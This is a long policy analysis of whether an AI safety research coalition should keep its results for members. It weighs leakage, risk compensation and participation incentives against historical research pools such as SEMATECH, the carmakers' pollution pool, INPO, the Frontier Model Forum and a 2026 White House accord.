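Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's decision to keep research private was useful partly because others could learn from its consequences. But outsiders can't judge how much good or harm the unpublished research would have done. MIRI had also turned towards policy and public outreach by 2024, so its example is better evidence of why a safety group might choose secrecy than of whether secrecy works.

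In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a different danger, that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, the race becomes so close that the leader can't slow down without losing its place. He imagined a finished system that needs another six months of safety work. A developer with a long lead could do that work, but in a close race a less careful rival might overtake a developer that paused to do it. Developers in a close race would also find it harder to accept a safety measure that slows the system down.

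Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques, unlike openness about other research, was clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He also suggested that outside researchers could be especially useful for safety work, because developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities. A coalition that keeps its safety methods secret loses criticism from these researchers.

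### Who secrecy should keep out

A good reason for secrecy is not necessarily a reason to share with members and exclude everyone else. The table compares the two.

| Reason for secrecy | Who should go without | How well a members-only rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous details | Anyone who doesn't need them or can't guard them | Poorly, because joining doesn't make a company good at security |
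| Tests that lose their value | All developers, including members | Poorly, because members could train on the questions |
| Defences that attackers can study | Attackers, and anyone likely to leak to them | Partly, because fewer recipients means fewer leaks, but a holdout's models need defending too |
| Methods that also raise capability | Developers that would use the added capability carelessly | Well, if the obligations restrain what members do with it |

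The argument from capability comes closest to supporting a club. A developer that has promised to delay dangerous models can do less harm with a powerful training method than one that has promised nothing. MIRI similarly wanted to be able to share findings with other closed safety groups, or with groups strongly committed to security and the common good.

But MIRI's idea was to choose recipients by their conduct. A coalition does the same only if it sets demanding obligations and checks that members meet them. If it lowers its standards to attract holdouts, membership no longer shows that a developer can be trusted with the method.

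Even a strict coalition has to decide whether to give all its members a method that raises capability. Sharing it would bring the slower members closer to the leader and might create the tight race that Bostrom feared. The developer that found the method may do better to keep it private or share only the part that improves safety.

### When safer methods lead to faster development

People sometimes take more risk when a safety measure makes an activity less dangerous. A climber with a better rope, for example, may try a harder route. This is called risk compensation, and it could make both publishing and pooling safety research less useful than they seem.

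*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this problem. In the model, developers can build more capable systems by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given capability safer, but developers may respond by building more capable systems to beat their rivals. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel out the whole safety gain. Total risk can even rise, but the group considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires very restrictive assumptions.

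Developers that care little about safety may have less room to take more risk when a new safety method arrives, because they may already be building the most capable systems they can. In that case the method makes their systems safer. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. This supports giving safety methods to careless holdouts, although the model leaves out the possibility that a safety method also raises the limit on what they can build.

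Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much of a safety gain competing labs might undo. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human experts. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. In the main scenario, each chooses 50 per cent, this advance takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan took the last two figures from another group's worked example and doesn't present them as estimates.

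Gan then made safety research more productive, so that each month of it removes more of the danger. Labs respond by moving faster. The table shows the chance of catastrophe before and after they speed up.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if labs keep their old speed | After they speed up | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
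| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% | 29% |

At twice the baseline, labs put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, so they could not speed up further.

The labs keep most of the gain despite risk compensation, which is a good reason to continue safety research. But Gan's result applies when research becomes more productive at every lab. It doesn't show what happens when one lab gives a finding to another, and a holdout might offset a larger or smaller share of the gain by taking more risk.

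As a rough illustration, suppose the holdout in the earlier example gives up 30 per cent of the published method's benefit. Its risk outside the coalition rises from 1 per cent to 1.3 per cent, and the chance of joining at which secrecy breaks even falls from 70 per cent to 52 per cent. If the holdout gave up the whole benefit, the break-even chance would be 10 per cent, because publishing would make nobody safer.

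Risk compensation also gives a coalition a reason to share methods only with developers that have agreed to limits. A member that must keep its risk or its speed of development below a fixed limit can't use all of a safety gain to go faster. A requirement to run tests and publish the results is weaker, because a member can meet it and still speed up.

Gan applies this point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. A common limit on capability research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would stretch the 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 6 per cent.

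Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. Gan's conclusion differs from Bostrom's because it assumes complete and immediate openness, with every lab working from one shared frontier. Bostrom was concerned with labs that share much of their knowledge but still race separately to be first. Gan acknowledges that delays and private research would restore some of the incentive to race, and that findings would also reach foreign rivals. Gan treats publishing safety findings as a separate policy, so a coalition can't use this result to decide whether to publish them.

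Safety progress can also make restraint more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any time while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. The firms are safe as long as both stay below the threshold, but if either exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

The firms race when risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, which includes pausing to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes pacing possible in more cases, because firms that advance only as the safety threshold rises can earn more without taking any risk.

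The two models differ in how safety research reduces danger. In Gan's, more research reduces the danger at every stage, so a lab has less to gain by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises a threshold below which there is no danger, so firms find it worthwhile to stay below it. AI developers don't yet have such a threshold, which makes Gan's assumption closer to present conditions. A coalition that could agree on one, and measure how close each AI model was to it, might get more restraint from the same research.

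Faster safety research would not end racing by itself. In one version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh let the threshold rise almost as fast as firms can develop, and found that racing can continue if the risk is low enough. Because the danger in the model comes from the more advanced firm, a firm that slows down while its rival races loses profit and is no safer.

Their study also suggests that coalitions should be careful about reserving findings on unreleased models for members. When firms can hide new capabilities for longer, each can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and restraint is harder to sustain. A coalition that wants a holdout to slow down too may have to let the holdout see its members' progress.

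### Nuclear safety technology and rivals

Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. The United States had reason to help because an accidental or unauthorised launch by a rival could kill Americans. But helping might reveal how American weapons worked or make the rival's arsenal more useful.

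One such technology is the permissive action link, a lock that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s American officials made the general idea public, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt it. Early versions were simple enough that Soviet engineers who knew the idea could design their own, so the Americans didn't have to reveal their weapon designs or send anyone to help.

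Later devices were more complicated and more closely tied to the design of the weapon. Ding argued that sharing such technology requires tacit knowledge, so scientists from the two countries have to work closely together and trust each other enough to do so. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly measured each other's nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union collapsed, their laboratories built on those contacts to improve the protection of Russian nuclear material.

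The United States did not share its nuclear weapon locks with China in the 1990s, or with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. American officials worried about revealing too much about their own weapons, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons. But Pakistan accepted American training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites, which didn't require either country to give the other access to its weapons.

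These cases support sharing with rivals, but they are an imperfect guide to AI companies. The governments were protecting their own populations from a rival's accident, whereas a company bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. A lock also adds little to a weapon's explosive power, while a better training method may improve a model in every respect.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) addresses this second difference by recommending care that help with safety doesn't also advance Chinese capabilities. It suggests that procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents may be safer to share than technical methods. Such procedures could help a careless developer notice a problem, but the developer might still need a technical method to fix it.

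A coalition can explain a simple flaw to a holdout in a few pages, but teaching it to run a complicated safety training process may take months of work between engineers, who would see much of each other's systems. RAND concludes from the nuclear case that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, and such contact is easier to lose than to rebuild. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, reports that strategic competition has derailed official talks on the subject between the United States and China, ten years after the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing. Experts from both sides still meet there unofficially. If a coalition cuts off all contact with holdouts to pressure them, its engineers may lack the relationships they need when a holdout's model becomes dangerous and the members decide to help.

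## What earlier research pools did for membership

Rival companies have pooled research before, so a coalition's designers can check their estimates against what happened. The three older examples are SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers; the American carmakers' joint work on pollution control; and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects nuclear plants for the companies that run them. The Frontier Model Forum adds three years of evidence from AI developers, and the White House accord of September 2026 attracted two companies that had stayed outside the Forum.

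| Pool | What members kept | For how long | Who was outside | Members' own research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | First purchase of new machines, licences to its know-how | Machines: one year, later six to nine months. Licences: two years, later no time at all | Foreign-owned companies, many small American ones | Probably fell |
| Carmakers | Patents on pollution controls | 1955 to 1969 | Independent makers of control devices | Unknown |
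| INPO | Plant inspections, reports on accidents and near-accidents | Indefinitely | No American nuclear operator | Unknown |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings about threats and vulnerabilities | No fixed period | xAI, Nvidia, Chinese developers | Unknown |
| White House accord | No research | – | Amazon, Microsoft | Too early to tell |

### SEMATECH's head start

American chipmakers lost market share to Japanese rivals in the early 1980s. In 1987 a group of them formed SEMATECH to improve how they made chips, and it soon had 14 members. The US government paid about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year.

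*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that members paid dues of 1 per cent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million therefore owed 5 per cent, while one with sales of $3 billion owed 0.5 per cent. Members also lent engineers, who made up about 220 of the 400 technical staff and stayed in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months.

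In return, members got a head start. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH also licensed its own knowledge only to members for two years; then other American companies could license it for a nominal royalty. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) thought the members' commercial advantage "could be substantial".

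Non-members and equipment makers both attacked the one-year rule. It closed part of the market to a machine during its first year, which made it harder for the manufacturer to recover its costs. The rule also worked against SEMATECH's own plan to give its members stronger domestic suppliers, because a supplier that has to turn customers away will grow more slowly. From about 1990 the consortium did less research in its own plant and gave more money to American equipment makers. Spending on projects with them rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991.

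SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991 and also dropped the exclusive licence. Members kept the right to buy new machines first, which put them six to nine months ahead of everyone else.

The formula for exclusive value gives a rough estimate of what they gave up. Suppose a machine lost half its usefulness in 24 months and outsiders could eventually buy the same one. Members kept 29 per cent of its value to themselves under the one-year rule, and between 16 and 23 per cent under the right to buy first. If the licensed knowledge lost its usefulness at the same rate and could not reach outsiders any other way, its exclusive value fell from 50 per cent to zero.

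A safety coalition could face the same conflict. If it paid independent evaluators to develop new tests and then barred them from testing holdouts' models, it would weaken the evaluators it was trying to build up.

### Who stayed out of SEMATECH and who left

SEMATECH admitted only American-owned firms, and in 1988 it turned down a Japanese applicant. Irwin and Klenow say this was Hitachi's American subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, say it was NEC. Smaller American firms such as Cypress Semiconductor could have joined but didn't, and their executives said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. Even so, members accounted for at least 75 per cent of the American industry's sales, according to a history that Flamm and Wang cite.

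LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. The companies complained that they had joined to develop processes for making more advanced chips, while SEMATECH was spending the money on grants to equipment companies. The one-year rule, which gave members exclusive access, had ended only weeks or months before the first two announcements. But members had to give two years' notice, so LSI and Micron may have decided to leave while the rule was still in force.

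The two explanations overlap. Members gain less from a better machine that everyone can buy than from a process that only they know, so the change in research made exclusivity matter more just as SEMATECH was giving it up.

Some of these companies later came back. Semiconductor Digest (2007) reported that Micron had joined a single SEMATECH programme, on reducing manufacturing costs, because the programme's goals better suited the company's needs. A Federal Register notice (2011) lists LSI and Cypress among the companies added to the venture. Whether a company would pay for research seems to have depended a good deal on the topic.

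Intel, which stayed in SEMATECH, paid about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. Executives told government auditors that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily from person to person, which helps explain why members lent so many engineers. A non-member could buy the same machine a few months later, but its staff would not have spent a year in Austin learning how to run it.

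The research was more valuable to some members than to others. Flamm and Wang summarise a dissertation by John Horrigan that looked at share prices after SEMATECH announced technical progress. Prices rose strongly for members that also built computers or other systems, but hardly moved for companies that mainly made chips, such as Intel. Non-members also showed some sign of gaining, as one would expect if the results leaked.

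The best evidence that members valued SEMATECH is that they kept paying after its government funding ended in 1996. They put in more than before, although the one-year rule had been gone for about five years. A research pool can evidently keep its members with little formal exclusivity. But SEMATECH required only money and engineers from them, not product delays or inspections, so its record can't show how many would have accepted such obligations to get the research.

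### Whether pooling replaced members' own research

A research pool can raise its members' total spending by committing them to work that each would otherwise have left to someone else, or lower it by letting them stop repeating one another's work. Irwin and Klenow reasoned that SEMATECH could have raised members' spending by at most 1 per cent of sales, the amount of the dues, but could have lowered it by more.

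One study compared the research spending of 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993, six of which had been SEMATECH members. After allowing for each firm's usual spending, its age and conditions in the industry that year, it found that membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Using a figure of 1.4 points, it estimated that members together spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH, roughly three times their combined annual contributions to it.

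Companies can make this kind of cut without learning any less. If 14 companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine, the industry spends $140 million. SEMATECH could test it once for $10 million and share the result with all of them, saving $130 million.

Flamm and Wang got some of the original data from Irwin and Klenow but could not reproduce many of the results. In the published table, the figures for spending as a share of sales and as a share of assets were swapped. One estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms had no direct part in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates still varied a lot with the firms and years included. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The $300 million figure is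 too unreliable to use in planning a coalition.

Safety research could even see the opposite effect. Flamm and Wang point out that pooling can also lead to more research. Two companies may each have a promising project but find the groundwork too expensive to do alone. If they share it, both projects may go ahead. Similarly, a shared set of evaluations might make it worthwhile for each AI developer to study the faults that the tests reveal in its own model.

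If members did cut their own safety research, the loss could be greater than it was for chipmakers. A second team that examines a model for deception may catch a mistake in the first team's method, while a second team that tests a chipmaking machine mostly repeats the first team's findings. Members would also lose some of their ability to use the pool's results. A $100 million pool may therefore add less than $100 million of safety research.

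### The carmakers' pollution pool

In the early 1950s scientists showed that car exhaust was a major cause of smog in Los Angeles. The American carmakers responded with a joint research programme, run through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to license one another's patents on pollution controls without charge. The pool included General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, so almost no domestic carmakers were left to recruit. Those outside the pool were independent companies that had developed control devices and hoped to sell them.

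In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association and the four companies. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, or in buying patents from outsiders, and that they had installed controls only on dates they had all accepted. One disputed device was a valve that returns leaking engine gases to the engine to be burned. The companies put it on new cars in California from the 1961 model year. According to the government, they could have installed it nationwide in 1962 but agreed to wait until 1963.

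The alleged harm came from the sharing as well as from the agreed dates. Suppose a device costs $20 million to develop, and a company that has it alone for two years would earn an extra $30 million from royalties and sales, so it has a reason to develop the device. If it has to give the design to its rivals at once, the extra $30 million disappears, and it does better to wait for one of them to pay for the development. Being first could also be a disadvantage, because regulators who saw a working device would know they could make it compulsory.

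Events in California fit the allegation. State law required exhaust controls on new cars about a year after officials had approved two devices. The carmakers said they could not have theirs ready before the 1967 model year. In June 1964 the state approved four devices, all from independent companies, so 1966 cars would need exhaust controls. Competition from these companies, backed by the legal deadline, led the carmakers to announce within about two months that they could equip their 1966 models with their own devices, a year earlier than they had said was possible.

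The companies settled the case in the autumn of 1969 while denying wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls. It also required them to license the pooled patents, which had been a club good for 14 years, free of charge to anyone who asked.

The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the pool had slowed progress. The pool may also have done some good, since American Motors, by far the smallest of the four companies, could use designs it might not have been able to afford alone. Car buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, so the companies might have moved slowly even without an agreement.

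A safety coalition would ask members to delay a risky product, whereas the carmakers were accused of delaying a safeguard. But a rule that no member need adopt a new safeguard until all of them are ready would repeat that alleged fault. A rule that members share every safety result immediately might repeat it too.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Nearly the same fault had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the staff caught it in time, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not been warned. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, partly so that such warnings would reach other plants.

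INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years, with many of the inspectors on loan from other utilities. It also studies equipment failures and near-accidents and sends its conclusions to members. It does not publish the inspection results or these conclusions.

INPO has long defended that secrecy. It gave some of its reports on accidents and near-accidents to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them. In 1984 an environmental group requested copies under freedom of information law. Eight years later a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public.

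INPO keeps its reports confidential mainly because plant staff are more likely to admit mistakes if they don't expect to read about them in a newspaper. The purpose isn't to attract members, since every company that runs an American nuclear plant already belongs.

Nuclear operators had stronger reasons to join INPO. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that after Three Mile Island, each utility knew another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against them all. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute to compensation if an accident at any plant is serious enough. The industry's mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Insurance is a private good, so an insurer can easily refuse it to a company that stays out.

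Membership did not guarantee good behaviour. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. For years INPO had pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve the plant, without much success. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company's board a harsh report, and the two most senior executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

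Sharing also harmed these companies less than it would harm AI developers. Most American utilities at the time had a regional monopoly, so a company that explained its mistakes to another did not lose customers to it. In the participation test, the harm to a company when rivals get its results, *D*, was close to zero. Utilities could also usually recover safety costs from their customers. The government imposed many new rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much INPO by itself changed what its members spent on safety.

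After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, nuclear operators from around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which began work in 1989. The disaster had damaged the industry everywhere, and American operators responded by helping to extend the exchange of safety information to foreign plants rather than withholding it as a bargaining tool.

### Who joined the Frontier Model Forum

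Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had the same six members when its executive director testified to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months before its main members-only benefit, the warnings shared under the information-sharing agreement, was fully in place. Members did not finish signing that agreement until March 2025. The two companies may have joined partly because they expected the benefit, but the membership did not grow in the 15 months after the agreement took effect.

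The Forum has offered little exclusive research of other kinds. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million for research and evaluations since its founding, whereas SEMATECH spent $10 million in less than three weeks. The Forum's AI Safety Fund, which the founders and several philanthropists announced in October 2023, gives grants to independent researchers, whose published work is also available to non-members.

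The Forum also asks little of its members. It expects them to support its work and show a commitment to safety, but it doesn't inspect their models or delay their releases. A small benefit can be enough to keep members when the obligations are light. All six companies have stayed, but they might not accept stricter terms for the same warnings.

The membership list also doesn't show why other companies are missing, and a company could be kept out of the Forum even if it valued the warnings highly. The Forum's founders limited membership to developers of the most advanced models, which ruled out many companies that might have wanted the information. Chinese developers would face political obstacles on both sides. xAI was the most obvious American holdout, but its founder, Elon Musk, was in a long legal dispute with OpenAI.

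### Who signed the White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and all but xAI and Nvidia were Forum members. Amazon and Microsoft also belonged to the Forum, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) does not list them as signatories.

The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

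1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

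None of these layers gives signatories any research. The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), share best practices, which is the closest the accord comes to pooling knowledge. The news reports mention no joint research programme, shared tests or members-only data.

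xAI and Nvidia therefore accepted safety commitments without the inducement of pooled research. The commitments may not have cost them much. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that he suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over it. Nvidia's main business is selling chips, so rules for companies that train frontier models may affect it less than the other signatories.

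The companies may also have signed to gain the president's goodwill, delay stricter laws, or reassure a public increasingly worried about AI. The accord did not rule out legislation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that companies earn trust through safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". Such remarks at a White House event are poor evidence of why either company signed.

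Both newcomers had signed voluntary pledges before. In September 2023 Nvidia and seven other companies made commitments to the Biden administration, including one to share information about risks and vulnerabilities (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models (ETCentric, *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*). Their absence from the Forum therefore doesn't mean they rejected every collective promise about safety. They may find it easier to accept a government's invitation than to join an organisation their rivals founded.

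### How much these cases can reveal about motives

We cannot tell which companies would have joined INPO or SEMATECH without the research, because each pool differed from the others in several ways at once. INPO had complete membership and secret reports, but it also had insurance requirements, a powerful regulator and members that did not compete. SEMATECH had a research head start, but it also had a large government subsidy.

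Pools that attracted enough companies to start leave records, but a proposal that failed because nobody wanted the research may leave none. The recorded cases could also make pooled research look more attractive than it usually is.

Comparing one pool before and after a change is more informative than comparing different pools, because fewer other things differ. The evidence is still weak, because SEMATECH ended its exclusive rules while it was changing its research programme, and the Forum's warnings began when few companies were eligible to join.

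The Forum's unchanged membership is only weak evidence about whether the warnings attract members, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose three outside developers were eligible, and each had a 30 per cent chance of joining within 15 months if the warnings were a strong attraction, or a 10 per cent chance if they made no difference. If the three decide independently, the probability that none joins is 34 per cent in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should, after seeing none join, put the probability that the warnings make no difference at 68 per cent. With only one eligible developer, the figure would be 56 per cent, barely above the initial 50 per cent.

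## How to build a research pool when most results get out

The designers of a research pool can decide how openly it works, but they can't stop most of its results from eventually reaching outsiders. So they have to choose which results are worth holding back and what else to offer those who refuse to join.

### What to publish, delay or offer as a service

Secrecy is worthwhile only for results that the coalition could keep secret for some time. In the earlier example, the research is worth $100 million to a holdout and loses half its usefulness in 12 months. Keeping it secret for a month gives members an advantage of only $15 million, compared with $55 million for a year. If the pool publishes everything immediately, with good documentation, perhaps 95 per cent of the value reaches outsiders and the advantage is $5 million.

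The pool should immediately publish fixes for well-measured faults, since an outsider's AI agents could probably find substitutes within weeks. It should do the same with software for running tests and methods that mainly prevent catastrophes. Outside researchers can then look for mistakes, and the pool can more easily recruit scientists who want to publish. But members may be less willing to pay for research that everyone gets.

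Delaying publication suits results that improve products but do little to prevent catastrophes, and vulnerabilities that members haven't fixed yet. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A pool should also set the end date in advance, or members will argue over each result and whoever benefits most from secrecy will ask for more time.

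Delaying release leaves outsiders' models more dangerous, so the contract also needs an emergency exception. It could let an independent safety officer release a method early if a holdout's model seemed likely to cause serious harm. But a careless holdout could then expect to get the most important methods free.

Work that the pool's staff must repeat for each member is best offered as a service. Examples include running secret tests, reviewing a model before release and helping a member install a new method. Leaks hardly affect the value of these services. The pool needs a rule for whose model staff work on first when two members plan to release in the same month.

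### Three designs compared

The table puts three designs through the participation test, with obligations that cost the holdout $50 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Design | Exclusive value of the research | Member-only services | Holdout's gain or loss from joining | When outsiders get the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once, 95% leaks | 5 | 0 | −45 | At once |
| Publish after 12 months, 90% leaks | 55 | 0 | +5 | After a year |
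| Publish at once and add services | 5 | 50 | +5 | At once |

If the pool publishes its research immediately, it has to offer at least $45 million of services to persuade the holdout to join. The third design offers $50 million, so the holdout gains as much as it would from a 12-month delay, and no outsider has to wait for a safety method.

The delay is also riskier, because it works only if the results stay secret. Suppose the holdout would take 20 months on average to hire someone who knows a given result. It would sometimes do so within the first year, which alone lowers the exclusive value from $55 million to $45 million, so the holdout stays out. If results took 24 months to lose half their usefulness, the exclusive value would be only $36 million even with no early leaks. Neither change would affect the third design much. If all the research leaked immediately, the holdout would still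 break even.

The services in the third design are hard to pay for. If the holdout has to pay $15 million in dues, the services must be worth at least $60 million to it. Companies have no reason to join for a service that costs them as much as it is worth. The coalition needs services that are much cheaper to provide together, such as a shared testing team, or that a company can't buy, such as tests by a rival's staff. Otherwise it needs outside money, like the government funding that SEMATECH received.

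A coalition could also combine the designs by publishing half the research by value immediately and delaying the other half for 12 months. The exclusive value would then be $30 million, and the services would need to be worth only $20 million.

### Who sets the research agenda

Members are more likely to keep paying for research they chose. SEMATECH, for example, lost some members after its programme moved away from what they wanted. But AI companies may prefer projects that improve their products and vote against a study likely to make their own models look bad. The founders may also choose research that is of little use to holdouts. Before settling the agenda, the coalition should ask holdouts which projects they would pay for and check which published methods those companies already use.

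An independent scientific board could choose problems that companies neglect, including possible faults in a method that all the members rely on, but this research would probably be worth less to a company. Suppose spending $50 million on research is worth $70 million to the holdout if the members choose the problems and $30 million if the board does. An even split gives the $100 million in the example. If the board chose everything, the research would be worth $60 million, and a 12-month delay would leave only $33 million of exclusive value.

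But if the pool publishes everything at once, giving the board full control lowers the exclusive value only from $5 million to $3 million. A coalition that recruits members with services can therefore let independent scientists choose the research with almost no harm to recruitment. It still has to persuade its members to fund the board's choices.

### What each member must contribute

Money is the easiest contribution to check. Dues proportional to revenue keep the pool affordable for small developers, but the largest company pays the most and may need the research least. Members can also contribute staff, who bring know-how that money can't buy, though a company may send the people it can most easily spare.

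Members can also lend computing power. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that this would support smaller labs and protect safety work when resources are short.

A requirement to hand over research results is much harder to enforce, because the coalition can't see what a member has kept back. It also makes joining more expensive, because the holdout gives up its head start over rivals. With the figures used earlier, losing that head start costs the holdout about $11 million, which would turn its $5 million gain from either workable design into a loss of about $6 million.

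The pool can avoid most of this problem by funding new research instead of collecting what members already have. It should still require members to report dangerous faults, because other developers' models may have the same ones. If a member stops contributing, the coalition can cut off that member's access to its services at once.

### Whether to wait for enough signatures

The pool can start with whichever companies are willing, or its contract can take effect only once a set number of companies, or specific named ones, have signed. Starting early produces research sooner and lets holdouts judge whether the research is good. But holdouts can also read the published results and put off joining.

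Requiring a minimum number of members gives a company more reason to join when its signature decides whether the pool forms. If it refuses, the pool doesn't form and there is no research to leak, so the company loses the full $100 million of research rather than just the value reserved for members. It would gain $50 million by signing even if the pool published everything immediately. This assumes that the other companies would not produce and publish similar research separately.

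The rule works only if a company believes the pool will fail without its signature. If the contract needs five companies and six are willing, any one of them can stay out without stopping the pool. If only four have signed, they may be better off lowering the minimum than giving up, so a holdout can wait for them to lower it.

A company can also demand concessions if the pool cannot go ahead without it. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not reach that level without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

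A coalition could start the research immediately and apply the minimum only to the most expensive obligations. For example, a company might agree to delay risky releases only once its two main rivals had agreed to do the same. Early members would then not lose customers to those rivals while waiting for them to sign. But holdouts would have less reason to sign quickly, since the research would go ahead without them.

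### Making contribution compulsory

Governments could require developers to pay for safety research instead of leaving a coalition to persuade them. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $20 million to each of ten developers. No developer would pay for it alone, and each would like the others to pay. A compulsory charge of $10 million each would leave every developer $10 million better off. Since nobody would be paying for access, the results could be public from the start.

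Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes using insurance to create a research pool. Trout argues that developers do too little exploratory safety research because they pay large costs up front while much of the benefit goes to rivals. A law requiring them to insure against catastrophes through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would in effect force them into a joint research venture. The mutual would have a reason to fund research that prevents accidents, because its members would share the cost of claims.

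Insurance could also encourage developers to use the research, which a simple charge would not. The insurer can raise a developer's premium, or refuse coverage, if the developer ignores a method that works. The American nuclear industry's mutual insurer already uses inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in a similar way.

Trout favours a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes rather than routine losses, preferably through one specialised mutual insurer for a few major developers. The law would also bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owned, because it could then meet the requirement without any outsider checking or sharing its risk.

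Trout expects the proposal to favour tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling AI agents that may not be trustworthy, and possibly interpretability. Insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to their customers' existing products, so governments would still have to fund that work.

Insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Trout acknowledges this and argues that a well-designed insurer can more than make up for it. The evidence from nuclear power is mixed. Three Mile Island's operator already had liability insurance when the accident happened, and the industry improved after it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and its own mutual insurer. Trout sees this as a sign that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers, but the government also tightened its rules in the same period.

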